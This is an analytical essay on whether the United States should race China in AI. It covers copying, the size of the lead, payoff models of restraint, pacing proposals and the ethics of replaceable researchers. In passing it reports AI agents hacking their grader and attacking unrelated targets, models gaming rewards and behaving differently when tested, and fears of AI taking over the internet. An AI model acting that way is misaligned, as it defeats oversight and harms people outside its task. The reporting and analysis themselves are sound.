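The Soviet Union caught up partly by stealing American designs, and AI may be easier to copy than a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material. Even without theft, a company can distil a rival's model by training its own on the rival's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models in this way. Distillation undermines American domination by keeping China close behind, but it is a poor way for China to take the lead.

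A state that fears falling behind can also attack the leader. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on its data centres. They think the threat alone could deter such a bid. Whether or not they are right, data centres are large, depend on outside power and cannot be hidden, so a leader would have to protect them throughout the months its advantage was growing.

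Changing anything outside a computer also takes time. A better missile designed by an AI still needs a factory, materials, test flights and soldiers who know how to use it. CNAS found that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy use and slow responses had kept the armed forces from deploying them widely. If a rival needs seven months to match a model and an army needs five years to reorganise around it, both armies may end up with similar capabilities.

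Anthropic's strongest counterexample is hacking, which requires software but no new factories. The company's Mythos Preview model can find flaws in other software and combine them into an attack without human help. In the month before Anthropic published *2028*, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security flaws than they had fixed in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to search American systems for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them.

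A lead of a few months in hacking is clearly valuable, because the leader can use it to break into a rival's systems or to repair its own. The government and companies that hold the model decide which to do. But the advantage doesn't last long if CAISI's four-month gap in hacking is typical. The lead is a good enough reason to want American companies to reach such abilities first, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that whoever does so will rule the world.

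### Whether AI research could widen a small gap

People who expect domination have a good reply to most of this, which is that a small lead could grow. If AI can do AI research, the country with the best models will improve them faster, and the improved models will be even better researchers. A gap of months could then become too large to close before armies or factories make a difference.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on performance, compute and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

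Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did over the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

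Suppose a Chinese company is seven months behind the American leader, and both have been progressing at the same pace. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower keeps to the old one. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the gap in ability has grown from seven months' worth to nineteen. But an analyst who counted calendar months would see the lag grow only from seven months to nine and a half, because the follower has just reached a level that the leader passed two and a half months into the year.

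The example unrealistically assumes that the follower gains nothing from AI assistance or copying. Chinese companies can use capable models for their own research, and they can distil the leader's models. The published estimates show no clear widening of the gap so far. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in April to six in July, and Ahmed's article in November put the gap at up to nine. But the estimates differ by more than the two and a half months in the example, so they cannot rule out widening.

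METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less of it to AI. Once Anthropic's researchers could produce ideas faster, the company had good reason to give them more chips to test those ideas on. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

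In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding assistants were then too weak to explain this. Anthropic's speed-up came a year later and looks much the same, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit later. If so, the pace should now hold steady, whereas a feedback loop should make it keep rising. The next year of data will help show which explanation is right.

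Outsiders cannot settle the matter sooner, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Redacting them is a reasonable way to protect a lead, but it means citizens have to take the most important evidence about that lead largely on trust.

Davidson thinks AI could in principle keep improving its own software without new chips, and that the dependence of some methods on scale would slow this only a little. If he is right, this is the most plausible way for a lead of months to become decisive. Even then, the leader would have to prevent copying and sabotage, and its AI would have to do well at more than the well-specified tasks METR measured. The leader would also be a company, at least at first, so whether its advantage became the state's would depend on law, contracts and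 how much the government knew about it.

### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence for the common assumption in Washington that China's government is trying to reach AGI first. He warned that Americans who kept describing such a race might cause one.

Most of the specialists whom Thompson interviewed in September 2026 still see a difference between the two countries' approaches to AI. Sheehan points to Beijing's main AI policy, "AI+", which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, scientific research and many other industries. He says China's leaders care about AI more than any other technology, but they do not judge every development by whether AGI is near, as Americans tend to. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists do think about AGI but expect it to emerge slowly, through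 robots that learn from the physical world. She suspects that each country imagines the future it is equipped for, since China has factories but few advanced chips and America has the reverse.

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, however, both say that their goal is AGI, and a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to it. Chinese researchers are also publishing more about AI that could direct its own improvement. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. Yet he also says that they see themselves as "fast followers", who let the Americans solve the hard problems of safety and security and then build on the results.

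State spending is the usual evidence that China is racing to AGI, but it more clearly shows that China's government wants power from AI. Anthropic says that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and the House Homeland Security Committee calls the spread of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent. But the big chip programmes began years before the export controls, as Anthropic notes, and before most governments had given AGI any thought. Giving models away also makes more sense for a country that wants customers than for one that expects the first owner of AGI to rule the others.

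Military procurement is more worrying. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists see AI as the means to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them, and the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek's models for cyberattacks and drones. The House committee's report has a separate annex on Zhipu and the military's Cyberspace Force. None of this requires AGI, and an army can do a great deal of harm with a model that is eight months out of date. Taiwan would therefore be in danger even if Beijing had never joined the race to AGI.

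The competition argument can hold even if China isn't racing. China has the second-best AI, so if American companies stopped work tomorrow, Chinese companies would be ahead within a year without changing their plans. China's aims matter more for how fast American companies have to go. If China is determined to build powerful AI first, whatever it takes, every month might count. If it is instead a fast follower that relies partly on American discoveries, the United States could slow down somewhat and still be ahead, because China would have less to copy.

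## Whether going faster makes the outcome better

Whether American companies should use their lead to slow down depends on how haste affects the outcome. Building powerful AI first does a country little good if it can't control that AI, or if it starts a war in the process.

### When racing stops paying

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that represents the advocates' view, then change its scores in three steps. The table gives one state's score in each situation, and its rival faces the same choices.

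| | Both hold back | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of haste | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Including the dangers of haste in the payoffs makes a race worse for every state, but it gives no state a reason to leave. If its rival is racing, a state still gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

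Doubts about domination lower the score for racing alone to 3, so a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not. Racing still scores higher if the rival races, so a government that saw even a 1 percent chance of that would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with these scores, which is right only if "dominant" means strictly better in every case.

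Restraint can be the better choice only in the last row, where they raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 because, they argue, cooperating states could agree on safety rules, work together against misuse and make war less likely. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one-third.

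Only the order of the scores matters, so one-third is an illustration. A bigger problem is that the score of 5 assumes cooperation that hardly exists yet. Two states that happen not to race but have agreed on nothing are still in the third row.

The tables alone therefore don't make their case. A further claim is that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too. Suppose the rival holds back 80 percent of the time if the state holds back, but only 20 percent of the time if the state races. With the scores in the third row, holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. Even with the advocates' own scores, both choices are worth 2.4. This argument holds only if the rival can see the restraint and has time to respond, but states develop AI over years and watch each other closely.

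Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest, in a footnote, that losing control of AI could be much worse than losing the race. If mutual racing scored −1 instead of 1, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. But a rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI, and the catastrophe would spread beyond its borders, so the score of 0 for holding back alone would have to fall too. The choice then depends on how much danger the second racer adds, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what, since they think no such rival exists.

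### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rank the outcomes similarly. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that the first state to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. So even a state that could race alone should prefer that nobody raced.

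They call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is for both to race, but in a trust dilemma it is also stable for both to hold back, because neither then gains by starting to race.

How much trust this takes depends on the scores. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3.5, racing alone 3, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. Holding back is worth 3.5*p* and racing 1 + 2*p*, so restraint pays only when the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. In general, restraint pays when

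*p* > loss ÷ (loss + gain)

where the loss is how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race along with the rival, and the gain is how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone. In the example the loss is 1 and the gain is 0.5.

Katzke and Futerman's scores of 10, 2, 1 and 0 lower the threshold to one-ninth. (Their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but the text shows that they mean the one that races.) They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That follows from their score of 10 for mutual restraint, which is five times their score for winning. Someone who thinks a victory for their own side would be nearly as good as an agreement needs strong evidence that the rival is holding back, while someone who expects the winner to lose control of its AI needs much less. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree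 about racing because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

A state may also race despite knowing the risk. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 90 percent chance of controlling it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. So it goes ahead and accepts a 10 percent risk to human survival.

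The calculation is different for the world as a whole. If China would also lose control one time in ten, stopping cuts the risk to human survival from 10 percent to 2 percent but brings an 18 percent chance that China dominates everyone else. The American researcher might reasonably dislike both options. But if she builds AI for the world's sake, she can't count Chinese domination as equal to losing control of AI merely because her government does.

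Trust also depends on what each side can check. Superintelligence has seemed to require enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman would also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. They concede that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, because armies and civilians use the same models and inspectors would learn too many military secrets. They would therefore limit the treaty to projects that aim at superintelligence. They acknowledge that better algorithms could make such projects smaller and harder to find, and Kaplan's disclosure about training compute suggests that this is already happening.

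### Three dangers of hurrying

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers behind the low scores for racing: a rival could overtake the country that started the race, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI.

The United States is ahead now, but it could lose the race if its urgency provoked China into an all-out effort. People who use competition as a justification tend to overlook this, because they compare an American victory with a Chinese one without considering that a race changes the odds of each.

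War could start in several ways. Military AI speeds up combat and leaves less time to think in a crisis, which might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two of them could go to war with each expecting to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the leading project's work, its lead won't last, and if they can't, a rival has more reason to attack the project to stop it.

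Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over data centres that look harmless. The fear that would start such a war also drives the race, so a government that doubts AI can bring domination has little reason to attack or to race.

Losing control of AI is the least familiar danger. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and nobody knows how hard that will be for AI much smarter than people. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking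 AI by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite a review from the same year, which found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

Going faster makes alignment harder, whatever its initial odds of success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, new generations of models arrive in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study each one and use it for safety work. Testing also loses much of its value in a race, because a company that finds its new model dangerous may feel unable to hold it back with a rival close behind.

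Even perfect alignment would remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. People could still misuse AI that obeyed them, perhaps to seize power at home. They could also start a war to stop a rival from getting such AI. Rapid changes could accumulate until institutions collapsed, and competition could lead people to hand more and more decisions to AI until they controlled little themselves. Dealing with these dangers takes laws, negotiations and public argument, which AI research cannot speed up nearly as much as it speeds up AI development.

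### Whether a lead buys time for safety

One good reply from advocates of racing is that the leader has time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead during the most dangerous period and spend the time on alignment. Anthropic made a similar case in May 2026 and also argued that a larger lead would help American experts in safety talks with Chinese experts.

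If the United States and China would otherwise progress at the same pace, a seven-month lead gives the United States seven extra months in total, whether it stops or slows down. It could stop for seven months before China caught up. Or it could go at half speed, in which case China would catch up after 14 months, during which American companies would have made seven months' worth of progress.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. A seven-month lead is shorter than both estimates. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May would match Amodei's estimate, but the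 United States doesn't have it.

A lead might go further than this if China depends on copying, because Chinese companies would then slow down when American ones did. *America First*, a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that American laboratories could slow down together and keep most of their lead. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from what American companies have already made public. The result could greatly strengthen the case for slowing down without a treaty.

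But a single company can't use its country's whole lead to slow down. If another American laboratory is only weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic can wait only weeks before that laboratory catches up, however far behind China is. To use the national lead, the companies would have to slow down together, and Amodei concedes that some ways of doing so are legally difficult without the government's help.

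Getting a bigger lead also means hurrying now to be careful later. That might be sensible if safety researchers needed better models to study, and Amodei says this was once true. He writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, researchers no longer need to wait for better models, which was the best reason for postponing caution.

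### The race as a reason not to regulate

Companies and governments more often cite the race as a reason to avoid precautions altogether. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that China would win without it, but the ban did not become law. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that year that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In its advice on the government's AI plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

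Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that dropping the rules would not even bring the promised advantages. The lead does not last, since by one measure it shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. (Percentages are a poor measure of the lead, but estimates in months also show that it is short.) Abiri also argues that everyone is less secure without rules. For example, checks on orders for synthetic DNA make it harder to build a biological weapon, whichever country has the best AI.

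Abiri also claims that regulation often speeds up innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This is his weakest point, because a review he cites found that environmental rules usually have small effects on competitiveness. But small effects are enough for his argument, because a government needs a good reason to give up useful rules that do little harm to competitiveness.

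Anyone who hears that a rule would let China win can ask how many weeks it would delay American companies. A safety test that delayed every American model by three weeks would use up about a tenth of a seven-month lead, and less if Chinese companies were waiting to copy those models, since they would be delayed too. The competition argument counts against rules that cause delays of many months, such as a ban on training new models, but people mostly use it against rules that cause much shorter ones.

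The argument from national competition also appears in Europe. The European Commission's April 2025 AI plan aims to make the continent a global leader and stresses competitiveness. A European founder may therefore hear that European rules are helping America win, much as American companies complain that American rules are helping China.

### From urging a lead to urging a slower pace

Amodei had long argued for a bigger lead. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, he called export controls "even more existentially important" than before, in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. In September 2026 he changed his emphasis. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

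Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, in an incident involving the company Hugging Face, had launched cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

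His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

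According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already made a similar request in July, calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wanted to keep the export controls. So he had changed his mind about speed but not about who should lead. In September he had written that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, a claim that critics on both sides doubt.

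### Objections to pacing

One objection to pacing is that if American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the gap shrinks, and a long enough slowdown would put China ahead. This is a sound objection to an indefinite slowdown by one country, but it is much weaker against a slowdown that ends before the lead does. Amodei would also keep the chip controls that he thinks maintain the lead. But by the arithmetic above, he can't have the year or two he wants unless the lead is longer, the follower slows down too, or there is a deal with Beijing.

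Lifland would therefore reverse the order. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This plan responds to the trust dilemma, because a pause that requires sacrifice is better evidence of restraint than an essay. But it would use up months of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

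Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. The assertion matters because pacing within the democracies may be enough if careful companies can make the risk very small within a year or two.

Another objection is that pacing serves Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei came to see the need for a slower pace when his company was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. His newsletter about the article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks the industry cannot restrain itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

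Karpf is right about the penalties, and Amodei partly conceded the point in November by calling for legislation. The charge of self-interest is harder to judge. A limit on the pace of frontier development mostly restrains the leading companies, and their competitors can catch up. That may be why the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the September essay. But a rich company can handle paperwork and audits more easily than the European founder's team of twenty, so she has reason to check any such law for exemptions.

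A third group of critics objects that Amodei still describes a race. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war, and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is more sympathetic and agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never shows how a better model would lead to military domination, or considers how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. And if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume Americans would still control it.

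The most serious question for pacing itself is how China would react. In the payoff tables, mutual restraint is worth the same to both states. In Amodei's plan, China would accept limits while the United States kept its lead and its export controls. China might still agree, because a catastrophe would kill Chinese people too. But the Chinese engineer could fairly describe the offer as a request to stay in second place. If mutual restraint is worth less to China, Americans have less reason to trust that China will hold back.

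### What the two governments and OpenAI did

President Trump did not take up the idea of a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will continue to. He thinks a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, according to a September New York Times headline they cite. His confidence doesn't address Amodei's worry, because being ahead of China doesn't give anyone control over their own AI. But his administration did accept part of the plan. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

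Some Chinese experts had called for cooperation well before Amodei's essays. In a February 2025 article that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that China and the United States could keep AI under control if they worked together. She was not endorsing Amodei's plan, which calls for limits that preserve an American lead rather than cooperation between equals.

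Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, steps that Amodei applauded. A hotline could reduce the danger of war by keeping an AI accident from looking like an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's research. IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. That would do much more than the hotline to build the trust needed for restraint.

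OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan replied that this would be easy to game.

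In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination is so hard when some of the people supposedly trapped in the race say that AI is a huge and imminent danger. By December, the leaders of two of the three frontier companies had publicly asked for limits. Their employees can now cite those statements when a manager says that competition with China leaves no time for another safety test.

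## What one person's or company's work changes

Someone who has decided whether her country should develop AI faster still doesn't know what difference her own work makes. People who are uneasy about a job often hear that taking it makes no difference, because somebody else would take it if they didn't.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of this excuse in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just finished a chemistry doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job would otherwise go to a contemporary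 of George's who has no scruples and would push the research along faster. He admits that he wants George partly because the other man alarms him.

The American researcher could easily be in George's position. If she refuses to work on a government contract, her manager may give it to a colleague who thinks safety tests are a waste of time.

### What George should do

A consequentialist judges an act only by its results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure those results in happiness. On this view George should obviously take the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons arrive more slowly.

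Williams thinks this is the wrong answer. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Consequentialists have to accept that idea, because they think a result is equally good whoever produced it. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may have built his life partly around opposing these weapons. The utilitarian tells him to set that aside because another man's enthusiasm changes which choice has the best results. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning that it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from.

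Williams doesn't think integrity always comes first. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, will shoot one. Williams supposes Jim probably should, and objects only that utilitarians find the answer too easy. He leaves open why the two cases differ, but suggests it may matter that the villagers are real people standing in front of Jim. Most of the people a rival's AI might harm are hypothetical or far away, so the researcher's case looks more like George's.

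One of his own examples of a deep commitment, the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, weakens his argument. If that is George's commitment, he serves it by taking the job and keeping the keener man out of the laboratory. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses the case of Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism but worked for his uncle's capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it. The weapons job violates George's integrity only if he is committed to not making such weapons himself, whoever else makes them. Many people do have commitments of that kind, such as pacifists who would refuse to join the army even if they could reduce the killing by shooting badly.

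So the researcher has to work out what she objects to. If she objects to the harm her government does, she should care a great deal about whether refusing would reduce it. If she objects to having any part in that harm, calculating the effect of her refusal won't change her mind, and Williams would say it shouldn't.

### Somebody else will

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" examines the excuse in its title. He begins with a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons because somebody else would do it anyway. He points out that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since someone else would take those jobs too. Yet the excuse is hard to refute for people who care only about results.

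Glover first answers a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, to ease their consciences, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager this time, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it, even a share too small to notice. A researcher who is one of a thousand people training a model therefore can't treat her share of the harm as zero.

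A lead of some months in AI is a matter of degree, because each piece of work can lengthen it slightly. A decisive strategic advantage would be more like winning an election, which either happens or doesn't. One vote changes who wins only if it makes or breaks a tie, and one person's work would likewise have only a small chance of changing the result.

Glover doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?", because if every qualified person accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the result would be the same as for one person. He puts more weight on side effects. A chemist who declines a weapons job can look for useful research, which the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and does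 as little as he can without getting fired, he has to lie constantly, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

He also describes "spirals", in which people respond to how many others have already done something. For example, when people sell a falling currency, confidence drops and more people sell. Similarly, one refusal might make the next a little more likely, though it is hard to know where a spiral starts.

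Side effects aren't always a reason to refuse. Glover admits that a chemist with a large family, no influence and no other offers might do more good by accepting the job. He distrusts the principle, taken from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world but not through me. He argues that other people usually suffer when one person refuses in order to avoid doing wrong, and that we can admire someone's character while thinking they made the wrong choice.

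The excuse that someone else would do the work also assumes that a replacement exists. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once used this idea, which it called replaceability, as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised for its simple version of the argument in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). If the best candidate for a skilled post declines, the employer may leave it empty or hire someone noticeably worse. If the candidate accepts, the person who would otherwise have taken the post does something else, which has its own effects. Even if half of the harm would have happened anyway, the other half may still be a lot of harm.

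Few people can do the most advanced AI research, so a leading researcher is hard to replace. This makes her more useful to her country and also more responsible for whatever her work makes worse.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what replaceability can and cannot do. Every number in it is illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | rise in the chance that one's own state leads instead of the rival | 0.1 |
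| *q* | chance that one's own state abuses a lead | 0.2 |
| *q′* | chance that the rival abuses a lead | 0.5 |
| *S* | gap in value between a lead used well and one abused | 100 |
| *k* | added risk of catastrophe from the extra speed | 0.025 |
| *C* | cost of a catastrophe | 200 |
| *r* | replaceability, as the share of the work's effect that would happen anyway | 0.8 |

The rival is 30 percentage points more likely to abuse a lead, so it is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 points to have one's own state lead instead. The work makes that 10 percentage points more likely, a benefit of 3 points. The extra speed costs 0.025 × 200 = 5 points. The work therefore does 2 points of harm overall, but four-fifths of its effect would have happened anyway, which leaves a net value of −0.4. In symbols:

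net value = (1 − *r*)[*d*(*q′* − *q*)*S* − *kC*]

Ten percentage points would be an enormous effect for one researcher. If she does a thousandth of this work, both *d* and *k* become a thousand times smaller, and the net value is −0.0004, which is still negative.

With the other numbers fixed, the work breaks even when *k* is 0.015, so she only has to judge whether the added risk of catastrophe is above or below 1.5 percent. If she thinks worse of her own government and raises *q* to 0.35, the break-even point halves to 0.0075. If she thinks both governments are equally likely to abuse a lead, any added danger makes the work harmful. Nobody has a good estimate of *k*, and *q* and *q′* depend on how the two governments behave.

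The next table varies replaceability, and its last column shows what happens if the work adds less danger. These numbers are illustrative too.

| Replaceability *r* | Net value if *k* = 0.025 | Net value if *k* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If an identical worker would take a researcher's place, her work does less harm or less good, but harmful work doesn't become useful. A researcher who believes that her work makes the world more dangerous can't justify it by saying that someone identical would replace her, because that shows only that refusing would achieve little.

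The job may have other benefits, which count in full if her replacement wouldn't provide them. MacAskill uses this reasoning to defend taking some morally controversial jobs in order to give the salary away. Suppose the researcher's donations would do 1 point of good and her replacement would keep the money. With *r* at 0.8, the job's total value is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6. If nobody would have replaced her, the total would be −2 + 1 = −1. Replaceability can therefore change the decision, even though the effect of the work itself is still harmful.

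MacAskill does not extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man or concentration camp guard. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog objects that the harm can far exceed any donation. It cites a Wall Street veteran who thinks the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the damage by giving away everything they had ever earned. MacAskill could reply that most of the damage would have happened without any one of them. But that reply depends on an accurate estimate of *r*, and people who want a well-paid job have a reason to skew the estimate in their own favor.

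### When the replacement would act differently

George's replacement would not be identical to him, which is why the older chemist has a point. In a case like that, the calculation has to include both people:

net value = effect of one's own work − *r* × effect of the replacement's work

Suppose, again for illustration, that the researcher would do 2 points of harm and the careless colleague 5, with *r* still at 0.8. If she takes the work, the net value is −2 + 0.8 × 5 = 2. Her work is harmful in itself, but she does good by doing it in the colleague's place. Because there is a one-in-five chance that nobody would have done the work, this holds only if the colleague would do more than 2.5 points of harm, rather than just more than her 2.

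An applicant may instead speed things up more than her replacement would, because employers try to hire the most productive person. If she would do 4 points of harm and the replacement 2, the net value of taking the job is −4 + 0.8 × 2 = −2.4.

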